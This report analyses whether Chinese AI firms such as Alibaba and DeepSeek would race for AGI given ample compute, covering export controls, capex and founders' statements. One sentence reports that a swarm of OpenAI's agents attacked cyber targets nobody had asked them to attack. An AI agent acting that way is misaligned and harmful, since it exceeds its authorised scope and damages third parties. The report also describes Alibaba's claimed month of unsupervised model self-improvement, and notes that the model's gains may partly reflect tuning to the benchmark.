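# Would Chinese and other non-US AI firms pursue AGI aggressively if they had enough compute?

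## What exactly is being asked, and why is it hard to answer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. A few American companies, most prominently OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build it, and they have far more computing power than most foreign firms. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release strong models some months after the American companies do, usually with much less hardware. Companies in Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan and Canada also build models.

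The question is what Chinese and other non-US AI firms would do if compute were no longer scarce. They might try to reach AGI first, or they might continue as fast followers, quickly reproducing at lower cost what the leaders have shown to work and making their money from applications. This is a conditional forecast, so a person can answer it without thinking that compute is likely to become plentiful.

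### The terms, and how far off "enough" is

People set different thresholds for AGI, which matters when a chief executive claims it as a goal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, quotes him as saying that wages make up half of world GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. The usual Chinese term adds to the ambiguity because it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does several jobs rather than one.

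Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for it, requiring that it reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology.

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models, and engineers measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or electric power. Developers use it for experiments, for training, and for running finished models for customers, and a chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, so a shortage matters more each year. At that rate, a lab that adds no compute for a year ends up with about a quarter of what it needs to keep training frontier models, which are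 general-purpose models at or near the best capability of their time.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly chips and data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

Export controls are the US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington introduced them in October 2022 and has revised them often. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* recounts that in 2023 Washington moved to stop Chinese companies ordering Nvidia's best chips through overseas affiliates. Many then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-east Asia. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this renting by covering certain overseas data centres that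 provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth.

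Beijing also restricts the supply of chips. It has effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved for sale to China, to push firms towards domestic hardware.

Estimates of the compute gap vary, partly because they count different things. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs work with ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The Institute for Progress compares only the top labs in each country and gets a ratio of roughly 16 to 1, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also uses. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US national advantage at about 9 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms.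 It projects that by 2030 the ratio will fall to 3 if Washington takes a transactional approach and China's own chip production grows well, or reach 17 if Washington enforces its controls strictly and Chinese production disappoints.

Even in Rhodium's most generous case, Chinese firms would have only a third of the American total in 2030, so China as a whole is some way from having enough compute. But "enough" can also sensibly mean that a single company could train a model at frontier scale, run the experiments that lead up to it, and still serve its customers. That doesn't require national parity, and Alibaba could conceivably reach that point while China stayed well behind the US.

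### What would count as aggressive pursuit

"Aggressively" needs a meaning that doesn't depend on how loudly anybody talks. A firm pursues AGI aggressively if it passes four tests:

1. AGI is the aim of the people who control the budget. A head of research who dreams of AGI counts for little if the chief executive, the board or the main shareholder wants cloud sales.
2. Research and training get first call on compute. When chips run short, paying customers wait and the experiments go on.
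3. Spending runs well ahead of revenue. The firm buys machines that its present business could not justify.
4. The firm gives up other business for it. It closes product lines, turns customers away, or moves its best people off work that earns money.

These tests are about what a firm does, and beliefs count only for the people who control the money. ChinaTalk's staged debate from early 2025 uses a different notion, "AGI-pilled", for people who think AI will probably surpass humans in essentially every cognitive domain within years rather than decades. Someone can believe that and still run a company cautiously.

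At least one outside benchmark exists for how much priority an AI firm gives research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, titled "Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments". Few Chinese firms are likely to provide a comparable figure.

None of the four tests is strong evidence on its own. Ordinary cloud companies also have heavy capex when they expect demand, because they can rent the machines out. A small lab may put training first for reasons that have little to do with AGI. Mint reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise the money they run on. Giving up a profitable business is the hardest of the four to explain by other motives.

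### Constraint or preference?

A lab that badly wants AGI but can't get chips will probably build much the same model this year as a company that has no interest in AGI and wants to sell assistants to factories.

Both will try to limit a model's active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses for each piece of text, because these drive the cost of training and running it. A common method is the mixture-of-experts design, which splits a model into many blocks and sends each piece of text through only a few. Both will also store numbers at lower precision to save memory, and may use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Brookings describes Chinese developers doing most of this, and attributes their focus on efficiency and adoption to a combination of chip limits, thinner finances and government policy. That explanation seems right to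 me, and because several causes lead to the same behaviour, the behaviour is poor evidence about any one of them.

Bayes' rule shows the difficulty exactly. Call a firm a racer if it would chase AGI once it had the chips, and a follower if it would not, and let $E$ be something an observer sees:

$$\frac{P(\text{racer}\mid E)}{P(\text{follower}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{racer})}{P(\text{follower})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{racer})}{P(E\mid\text{follower})}$$

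Evidence changes the odds only through the last fraction. Suppose that 95% of racers short of chips and 95% of followers would build small, cheap models (the numbers are invented). The fraction is then 1, and an observer learns nothing about intent from one more small, cheap model. Now suppose that 60% of racers but only 10% of followers would put a sudden new supply of chips into one giant training run. Seeing such a run would multiply the odds that a firm is a racer by six.

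In ChinaTalk's debate on this problem, the "Believer" says that Chinese firms have no clusters of 100,000 chips because they lack the chips, and would build them if they could. The "Skeptic" replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that they are scattered across small and often underused sites. The Skeptic thinks China lacks belief in AGI. ChinaTalk found the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but warned that "China" is not a single actor and that the situation could change.

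The chip count is weaker evidence than the Skeptic suggests. Those million chips presumably had many owners, and a founder who believes in AGI can't use a rival's chips. The chips would be scattered if nobody believed in AGI, but also if a few people did and couldn't buy in bulk. Constraints also shape preferences. A company that has been short of chips for four years has hired people who are good at economizing and found customers who like low prices. If the shortage ended, it might keep those habits for a while or drop them within a quarter.

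Three kinds of evidence can be more informative. The first is choices that require a firm to give something up, such as turning away a paying customer. Statements are weaker evidence. Talking about AGI helps a firm recruit researchers and attract investors, whatever its plans. A lab that blames its distance from the leaders on compute, as DeepSeek does, may be right, but it would have reason to say so either way.

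Another piece of evidence is how a firm divides the chips it has. This is more informative when chips are scarce, because a firm with plenty can meet every demand for them without revealing its priorities. But firms rarely publish how they allocate their chips.

The last is what changes when the supply of compute loosens or tightens, and the November 2026 rule provides a test of tightening. Most reports so far describe delays. According to VOA, Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November date and may slip into 2027, and a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tencent has said its next model will be late, and that Alibaba has said its cloud growth will slow before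 recovering in 2028. The founder of a company that only builds applications told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that such companies have hardly noticed.

These delays show that a shortage of compute is holding back the firms that train large models. They don't yet show whether those firms intend to race for AGI, since a firm that was racing and one content to follow would both be late. Whether each firm prioritizes its largest training run or its customers when allocating its remaining chips will be better evidence of intent. American labs also cracked down on distillation in the same months, so some of the delay may have nothing to do with chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the distillation measures have an earlier effect, on the refinement of existing models, while the loss of rented compute hurts the big initial training runs behind flagship releases.

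A loosening would test the conditional more directly. The H200 approval could have been one, had Beijing let the chips in.

### Three answers, and why forecasters want to know

One answer is that Chinese firms would race to build AGI, because only a shortage of chips holds them back. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes close to this view in a report on AI in Wuhan, which describes AGI as a goal that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese companies and the national government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the firms would not race, because they and their governments want something else. A third answer is that a lack of money would stop the firms even if they had enough chips.

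The answer may well differ between firms, and it can change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that China is not racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea that there is a race takes hold.

Forecasters need the answer first to estimate how many actors might reach AGI. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said three to five US companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. If only a lack of chips holds the others back, each large new supply could add a contender, but otherwise the field could stay small even if chips were plentiful.

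The answer also affects what export controls achieve. Anthropic, which competes with the firms the controls restrict, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits the controls with defending the American lead. If a restricted firm would otherwise race to build AGI, the controls delay a rival attempt. If it is content to follow, they mostly make its products worse and give it a reason to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made a similar argument against tightening the controls.

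Another question is whether a slowdown by American firms would last. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed one in September 2026 because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors (recursive self-improvement) and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that this lead could grow to as much as nine months.

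ChinaTalk's later article presents a slowdown as less worrying, and its reasoning bears on intent. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-to-1 compute advantage should by itself give the leading labs a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI observes. Chinese labs therefore close about half of the gap by learning from the leaders' models, and they would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down.

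But that calculation assumes chips are scarce. With ample compute, most of the 13 months would disappear. A firm that had been following because it had to could then overtake the Americans, while one that follows because it benefits from following would slow down along with them.

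## Does Alibaba act as if it wants to build superintelligence?

Alibaba is an unusually useful case because its chief executive has openly committed it to AGI and, as a listed company, it has to publish what it spends. It owns the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, a large cloud business, and the chip designer T-Head, and it develops the Qwen models.

### What Eddie Wu has said

In February 2025 Wu called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal. He argued that AGI would cover 80% of human capabilities and that half of world GDP goes on wages. Multiplying these figures gives, very crudely, a market worth 40% of world output. A market that large could make a company badly want to build AGI, but it is almost as good a reason to plan to sell an AGI that somebody else invented first.

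He went further that September at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the full speech in English. Wu called AGI inevitable and said that AI would continue past it to ASI. He described three stages of development. In the first, models learn from people by training on text from the internet. In the second, where he placed the world in 2025, they act for people by breaking jobs into steps, using software tools and writing code. In the third, they improve themselves and surpass humans.

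Wu set two conditions for the third stage. First, models must learn from raw data about the physical world, because they now learn mostly from people's summaries of it. He gave the example of a car company that plans next year's car from customer surveys, and said an AI with access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better one. Second, models must be able to build their own training infrastructure, improve their data pipelines and upgrade their architectures.

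The first condition makes Alibaba harder to judge. If building ASI requires raw data from shops, factories and cars, then selling AI to shops, factories and carmakers is part of building it. Wu may be right about that, but the theory is also very convenient for a company that already has those customers, because almost any sale then counts as progress towards superintelligence.

Much of the rest of the speech was about cloud computing. Wu expected large models to replace operating systems, and he thought perhaps five or six giant AI clouds worldwide, including Alibaba's, would run them. He compared tokens, the fragments of text that models process and cloud companies bill for, to electricity.

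Afra, whose column on the speech ChinaTalk published, makes a good case that Wu meant what he said about superintelligence. Wu rarely speaks in public. Chinese technology companies had mostly kept quiet about grand visions since 2020, when the authorities cancelled the listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and then cracked down on one internet platform after another. Afra could not think of an earlier case of a major Chinese technology company seriously preaching superintelligence. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing the column, also found Wu sincere but thought investors were a better explanation for the new tone, since Alibaba's shares had jumped on the growth of its cloud business and the promise of more AI spending.

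If the speech was meant for investors, its effect has worn off. By November 2026 Alibaba was worth $216 billion, less than half its value just over a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*. Alibaba kept spending anyway, which is slight evidence that Wu was sincere, or at least that the whole programme wasn't just meant to impress investors.

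The emphasis had shifted by the next Apsara Conference. On 22 September 2026, Alibaba (2026) announced a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and projected that its Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 models would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. Wu justified the capacity target by demand. He estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people and imagined them doing 1,000 times as much as people, an increase of more than 33,000-fold. Joe Tsai, the chairman, talked about guiding AI from technological breakthroughs "toward value creation".

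Neither target is good evidence of a race for AGI. A column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, cites estimates by Goldman Sachs and others that Alibaba Cloud has about 4 to 6 gigawatts today. Alibaba therefore plans to expand its capacity three- to fivefold in six years, and some of that capacity would be machines that customers rent. The column also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft is planning 38 gigawatts by 2032.

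The parameter counts are ambiguous for a different reason. Qwen4-Max, the flagship that Alibaba released in November 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Yang (杨, 2026), in *阿里2027财年第二季度财报*, so the next models would be two to four times as large. But a standard approximation for the cost of training is

$$C \approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N_{\text{active}}$ the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Alibaba announced total parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model the total can double while the active part stays the same, and then training costs little more than before. A 10-trillion-parameter Qwen 5 could be one of the largest training runs in the world or a fairly economical one.

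### The self-improvement claim

In the same announcement, Alibaba said it had made progress in recursive self-improvement, which is closer to Wu's third stage. It said Qwen3.8-Max ran for a month without human intervention and completed 33 cycles of work on its own training. The updated model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, which an outside firm compiles from a set of benchmarks, rose from 40 to 45.

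Alibaba said the model designed the pipeline, validated data, ran successive experiments and diagnosed errors. The gains came from optimizing training and from post-training, the tuning that follows a model's long initial training run. The automated tasks include work on the training process and on the data, two of the three abilities in Wu's 2025 description of self-learning, but not the third, upgrading the architecture. Alibaba also did not claim to have automated the initial training run, which gives a big model most of its ability.

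The 33 cycles in a month were probably small experiments, or several ran at once. Elsewhere in the announcement, Alibaba says its cloud platform post-trained Qwen models in "just five days", and at that speed 33 full rounds done one after another would take five and a half months.

Alibaba left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the result. It didn't say how much compute it used, who set the goals, or whether the feedback came from tests similar to those in the index. If it did, part of the gain may have come from the model learning to do well on that kind of test. Alibaba also gave no comparison with human engineers, and a good team with the same chips might have gained more than five points in a month.

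That evidence isn't enough to call the improvement recursive, which would mean that each better version makes the next improvement easier or larger. Alibaba published a starting score and a final score, with an average gain of 0.15 points per cycle. Those scores could equally reflect gains that accelerated or gains that came in the first week and then stopped.

Outsiders can check the five-point difference, because Artificial Analysis can score both versions of the model. But the scores don't show how the model reached them, and Alibaba named no outside observer of the runs, so for now the only evidence that the month was "fully automated" is the company's word.

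A second experiment was more obviously commercial. Over more than 60 hours, the model made more than 10,000 calls to chip-design software and produced circuit modules for moving data around a chip. Alibaba says the modules take up 42% less area with no loss of performance. Smaller circuits make cheaper chips, and automated post-training makes a better product with fewer engineers, so a company with no interest in ASI would also have wanted to run both experiments. Still, they show that Alibaba is putting some of its scarce compute into automating AI research, though it hasn't said how much.

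### What the money buys

In his 2025 speech, Wu described a plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than Alibaba had spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in the previous ten years, as Rao (饶, 2026) noted in the Tencent News report *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

Alibaba has since started spending faster. Alibaba (2025) put its AI and cloud capex at about 120 billion yuan over the four quarters to September 2025. Rao puts its total capex at 67.8 billion yuan for the June 2026 quarter and 50.5 billion for the September quarter, which is nearly as much in half the time.

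The company can no longer pay for this from what it earns. Its free cash flow, the cash it generates after paying for capital expenditure, went from an inflow of 73.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2025 to an outflow of 46.6 billion the following year (Alibaba, 2026). The outflow was then 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter alone (Alibaba, 2026) and 34.5 billion in the September quarter (Alibaba, 2026).

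In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares, and it says all the proceeds will go into AI, mostly infrastructure. The sale raised about $10.2 billion, according to cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*, a little less than the $11.8 billion that flowed out over the two quarters. Alibaba held 488 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of September, enough to cover outflows at that rate for about three years.

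Alibaba's business of renting out computers can explain nearly all of this, even though it looks like a heavy bet on AGI.

A cloud company with customers waiting for capacity might spend as Alibaba does, whether or not it wanted to build superintelligence. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% in the September quarter, and its revenue from AI products more than doubled for at least the thirteenth quarter in a row. Rao reports that the cloud division's adjusted operating profit rose 121% to 8.8 billion yuan. Customers are now paying for capacity in advance, in large enough amounts that Alibaba mentions them when explaining its cash flow. Wu has said that he expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years, and that in such an asset-heavy business, spending has to come before growth.

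Alibaba's capex is even weaker evidence that it is pursuing AGI because some of those customers are AI developers trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba profits from their efforts whether or not it tries to build AGI itself. If DeepSeek or Zhipu built AGI, someone would still have to host it, and the five or six giant clouds Wu describes would presumably get the business.

The Qwen models fit this explanation too. In 2025 Wu said that Qwen had chosen openness and would become the "Android" of AI. Free models bring in developers, who then need a cloud to run them on. But Alibaba has kept its best model, Qwen4-Max, closed. IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) reports that it was released in November through Alibaba's own subscription plan and applications, with steep introductory discounts. A lab racing for AGI would keep its best model away from rivals, but a company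 that wanted to charge for access would also keep it closed, so the closure doesn't help show which of these Alibaba is.

The commercial explanation accounts least well for the cost of the model business. Alibaba reports its model lab and its Qwen applications as one division. In the September quarter, that division took in 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion on the same adjusted measure, three times its loss a year earlier and more than the cloud division's entire profit. A company that only wanted to rent out machines could host other people's open-weight models and avoid most of that loss.

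However, Rao reports that Alibaba attributes the wider loss partly to investment in AI capabilities and partly to the cost of running the Qwen app. Spending on the app is ordinary competition for consumers. Alibaba doesn't publish the split, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss comes from investment in AI capabilities. It also doesn't publish how many of its chips train Qwen and how many it rents out.

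### Alibaba and the four tests

The first test is whether the people who control the budget are aiming for AGI. Alibaba passes if Wu's word is enough, since he runs the company and has stated that goal more than once. But he has also given investors other goals, and in November 2026 these goals came into conflict.

On 17 November an Alibaba Cloud executive repeated the 20-gigawatt target and promised that spending over the next five years would far exceed 380 billion yuan, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】阿里雲：未未來一年在全球增設數據中心，香港為「重中之重」* (2026). Two days later, with the new American rule on overseas computing about to affect the company, Wu told analysts that he might lower both the 20-gigawatt target and capital spending. Caixin (财新网) reports in *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) that Alibaba also lowered its short-term forecast for cloud growth because of the chip controls. Wu expects growth of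 30% to 45% in the next financial year, after 53% in the September quarter. But he kept his long-term commercial targets of margins above 20% and $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in the 2031 financial year, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*.

The first test is inconclusive. A company that wanted AGI above all would be expected to defend its compute target and give up its margin. But Alibaba rents most of its overseas compute, Washington has now restricted such rentals, and no company can hold to a target for chips it can't get. The rule also costs Alibaba little revenue directly. JPMorgan analysts, quoted in The Business Times, estimate that AI sales abroad bring in less than 10% of its cloud revenue. So the compute target could fall and the 2031 revenue target survive without anybody having chosen between them. Still, the American rule did not oblige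 Wu to stand by a 20% margin, and Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, promised "disciplined investments" with attention to the return on capital.

The best evidence that Alibaba is a racer comes from the second test, whether research and training get first call on compute, because Alibaba has a rule for allocating its scarce chips. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu said that T-Head's top chips will go first to developing models, at Alibaba and at its closest partners. For inference (running finished models for users), Alibaba will buy a mixture of other chips.

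The reason may also be engineering. Training a large model needs thousands of chips working in step over very fast connections, while many separate, dissimilar machines can share the work of answering customers. Even a company that put customers first might assign its best chips this way. Some of the "partners" presumably pay, too.

Alibaba's accounts also contain some evidence in the other direction. Its cloud revenue grew by 53%, but revenue from outside customers grew by 64%, so revenue from Alibaba's own businesses must have grown by less than 53%. If the Qwen lab pays for its computing through those accounts, outsiders' use of the cloud is growing faster than Alibaba's own. This evidence is weak, though, because Alibaba sets its own internal prices.

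T-Head's role can support either view. Alibaba is already training the next Qwen on T-Head chips, and Wu expects them to be ready for very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. The V900, which Alibaba says has three times the performance of the current chip, is due to enter mass production in the same quarter. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), a report in a state-run newspaper, quotes Wu as saying that the expansion of capacity in 2027 and 2028 will make the pace of model development "more controllable". A lab that had lost access to Nvidia would need this kind of capacity to stay in a race.

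But Wu also expects replacing bought chips with Alibaba's own to raise the profit margins of the cloud and AI businesses significantly by 2028, which is reason enough to switch. Alibaba says its chips already serve more than 650 customers, including carmakers and banks, and it is preparing to list T-Head separately in Hong Kong. If Alibaba were convinced that its next few training runs would decide who reaches AGI, it might be more reluctant to supply chips, its scarcest input, to other companies.

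A former head of Qwen now has his own company, Pragmatik Labs, which has raised money at a $5 billion valuation, according to a headline that ran beside TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). He might have left because Alibaba kept giving the chips to customers, or because investors were offering terms like these. His departure is weak evidence of Alibaba's priorities because we don't know his reasons. The second test is also undecided, because we don't know how Alibaba divides its computing capacity between training and renting to customers.

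Alibaba passes the third test, which is spending well ahead of revenue. In the September quarter, its capex was nearly three times its revenue from AI products and more than three times its operating cash flow, and it has issued new shares to keep spending. Its heaviest spending is probably still to come. Rao reports that Wu expects the peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Yicai Global reports him saying that the peak is passing, but Rao's account fits better with Wu's expectation that cash flow will turn positive only in the second half of 2028.

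Alibaba passes this test, but that doesn't prove much. It expects its money back within three years, so its present business may justify the machines it bought. Alibaba also doesn't stand out in China. Its capex was 19% of its revenue, while Tencent's was 39%, based on the figures in City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

Alibaba fails the fourth test, which is whether the firm gives up other business for AGI. But keeping its shopping business shouldn't count too heavily against it, because without that business there would be much less money for Qwen. E-commerce made an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, more than four times what the cloud business made. Google has similarly paid for its research with money from advertising.

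Alibaba's spending on instant delivery of meals and groceries is harder to excuse, because it subsidised deliveries in the same months that it was short of cash for data centres. It named its investments in instant delivery and cloud infrastructure as reasons its free cash flow collapsed in the year to March 2026. It has since cut the delivery losses considerably, but it does not expect the delivery business as a whole to make a profit until the 2029 financial year.

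The Qwen team's own work is spread widely too. The Qwen app now helps with more than 20 kinds of services, from shopping to travel, and in October 2026 Alibaba launched an assistant for running online shops. Wu told analysts that he wants to develop models and applications together, and that in the long run he is more optimistic about products that combine the two. Under his theory of how AI gets its data, this strategy could still lead to ASI, but he would also pursue it if he had no interest in ASI.

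## Which other Chinese firms aim at AGI, and which do not?

DeepSeek has stated its aim of building AGI more clearly than any other Chinese firm. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, named AGI as the goal before the company had released a well-known model, and unlike Eddie Wu, he has no e-commerce or delivery businesses to run. He also controls the budget. He still owned 67.4% of the company after its November 2026 fundraising, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

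### What Liang said before DeepSeek was famous

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with computer models. In May 2023, 于 asked Liang why a hedge fund would want to build large language models (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). He answered that DeepSeek was "going to do AGI" and that language models were probably a necessary step. He guessed that human thinking may be a process of language, in which case a language model could become a human-like intelligence.

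Liang also distinguished research from replication. A firm that only wants to copy GPT-4 can work from published papers and code, and needs just a few training runs. Research requires many experiments and comparisons, which take more compute and better people. A fast follower would choose replication, but Liang chose research and admitted that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it.

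High-Flyer's purchases are better evidence of Liang's aims than his answers are. In 2021 it put 1 billion yuan into a supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. That was more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so Liang can't have been following the trend it started. He told Yu that a few chips would have been enough for trading alone. Outsiders can't check that, and a fund managing 100 billion yuan had an obvious use for machine learning. But he was clearly willing to buy far more computing power than most people in his position thought sensible.

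In July 2024, after DeepSeek's V2 model had started a price war, Liang gave a second long interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He said DeepSeek designed new model architectures, when most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama, because "our destination is AGI". Of the seven leading Chinese start-ups building large models, only DeepSeek did research without also making consumer applications. Its researchers could use the training cluster whenever they had an idea, without asking for approval. Liang expected AGI in two, five or ten years, and in any case within his lifetime.

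### The leaked minutes

The most detailed account of Liang's plans is an unconfirmed 42-page PDF that began to circulate in China in July 2026. It is apparently a transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May that lasted almost four hours. Software transcribed the recording, and an AI tidied the text without separating the speakers. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, looked for the original audio and didn't find it. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text when the state-owned outlet Yicai reported on it on 23 July.

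The transcript is probably genuine. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, obtained a record of the meeting, and that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the newspaper that the meeting took place and the contents were credible. 姚 points out that Bloomberg had also reported in May, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek's managers were telling investors that breakthrough research would come before short-term sales. The investor's statement is stronger evidence than Bloomberg's report, because a forger could have based the transcript on that report.

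The details are less reliable than the general points. In the copy that Huxiu (虎嗅网), a Chinese business site, published, Liang calls one of his own models "DDCP", while in 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) he calls it DeepSeek V4. Some of the numbers may be wrong in the same way.

Liang was also seeking money from the investors he was addressing, so he may have been trying to please them. But promising not to maximise profit is an unusual way to do that, and the message matches what he said in 2023, when venture capitalists disliked it.

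### From reasoning to robots

According to 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang compared reaching AGI to climbing stairs. The 2025 step was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The 2026 step is agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. After that comes continual learning, then AI that improves itself, and finally robots.

Continual learning is the step Liang cares about most. An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but today's models stop learning when their training ends, so they start each task with only that training and what the user tells them. Liang thinks that supplying all the relevant context every time is nearly impossible, and that this is what keeps AI from replacing employees. In the selection that Momentum Works (2026) translated, he says that DeepSeek has many promising ideas but has not made any of them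 work, and that nobody else has either.

He puts continual learning first because it would speed up DeepSeek's own research by letting models do more of the work of designing their successors. Without it, he says, people have to build general intelligence by hand, with enormous amounts of data and labour. He expects progress to accelerate once models take on more of this work, but he sees no single critical moment, and 凤凰网 quotes him calling the process a "gradual singularity".

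Liang puts robots last, although he thinks people will want them most because food, housing and transport are physical needs. He expects self-improving AI to work out how to build the robots. He sees little connection between world models, which learn to predict how a physical environment behaves, and how intelligent an AI can become.

Wu puts data from the physical world first, which suits Alibaba because many of its customers own such data. DeepSeek has few customers of that kind, and Liang's theory doesn't require them. Each man's theory of AGI fits the company he runs, so both theories deserve some caution.

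Liang has also changed his mind about how to reach his goal, which stayed the same for three years. In 2024 he listed DeepSeek's three main bets as mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text). By 2026 he considered multimodality a component that matters to users but isn't central to intelligence.

Liang wants each new model to be useful first to DeepSeek, so that the company can develop the next version faster, and he reasons that a model that helps DeepSeek will probably help other people too. A company that mainly wanted customers would start from what customers need. So far DeepSeek's needs and its customers' seldom conflict, since the coding agents that Liang puts first are useful to his researchers and also sell well. Hallucination, where models confidently state false things, is an exception. It annoys users, and Liang believes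 that better post-training could fix it, but he calls it a product problem and doesn't give it priority.

The daily work at DeepSeek is less visionary than its roadmap. Liang told investors that about half of his core researchers were labelling data, because the American labs had started on this earlier and with more money. A fast follower would also do this catch-up work. By contrast, he said, the search for continual learning needs ideas, so it takes few chips and nobody works on it full time.

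Despite that last remark, Liang's views on scale suggest that more compute would change what DeepSeek does. He believes that larger models are better, sees no ceiling yet, and says that DeepSeek would need more compute to train models larger than its present ones. He also plans to build large computing clusters, according to Reuters' account of the Yicai report in The Standard. His remarks imply that he would train bigger models if he had more chips, which is the closest any founder of a Chinese lab has come to answering this report's question directly. However, these are only statements, and he made them to investors.

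### What DeepSeek gives up

DeepSeek's R1 model attracted a surge of users in early 2025. According to the minutes, Liang knew he could spend heavily to keep them and compete with ByteDance for the consumer market. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that he decided not to, and later even considered closing the consumer products. He kept the products because their users were loyal and the upkeep was small.

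DeepSeek does better than Alibaba on the fourth test, giving up other business for AGI. But the chip shortage may partly explain Liang's decision, since running a free app takes chips away from research and DeepSeek had far fewer chips than ByteDance. A small company with no interest in AGI might also have avoided competing with ByteDance, though it would have been less likely to consider closing one of the most popular apps in China.

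Liang's low prices are harder to reconcile with a race to AGI. He told investors that DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months, and that customers hardly react to price at this level, so doubling prices would nearly double revenue. Yet he had cut the price of V4 to a quarter of its launch price, and his staff cheered. A company short of compute that wanted AGI above everything might be expected to charge more and spend the difference on chips.

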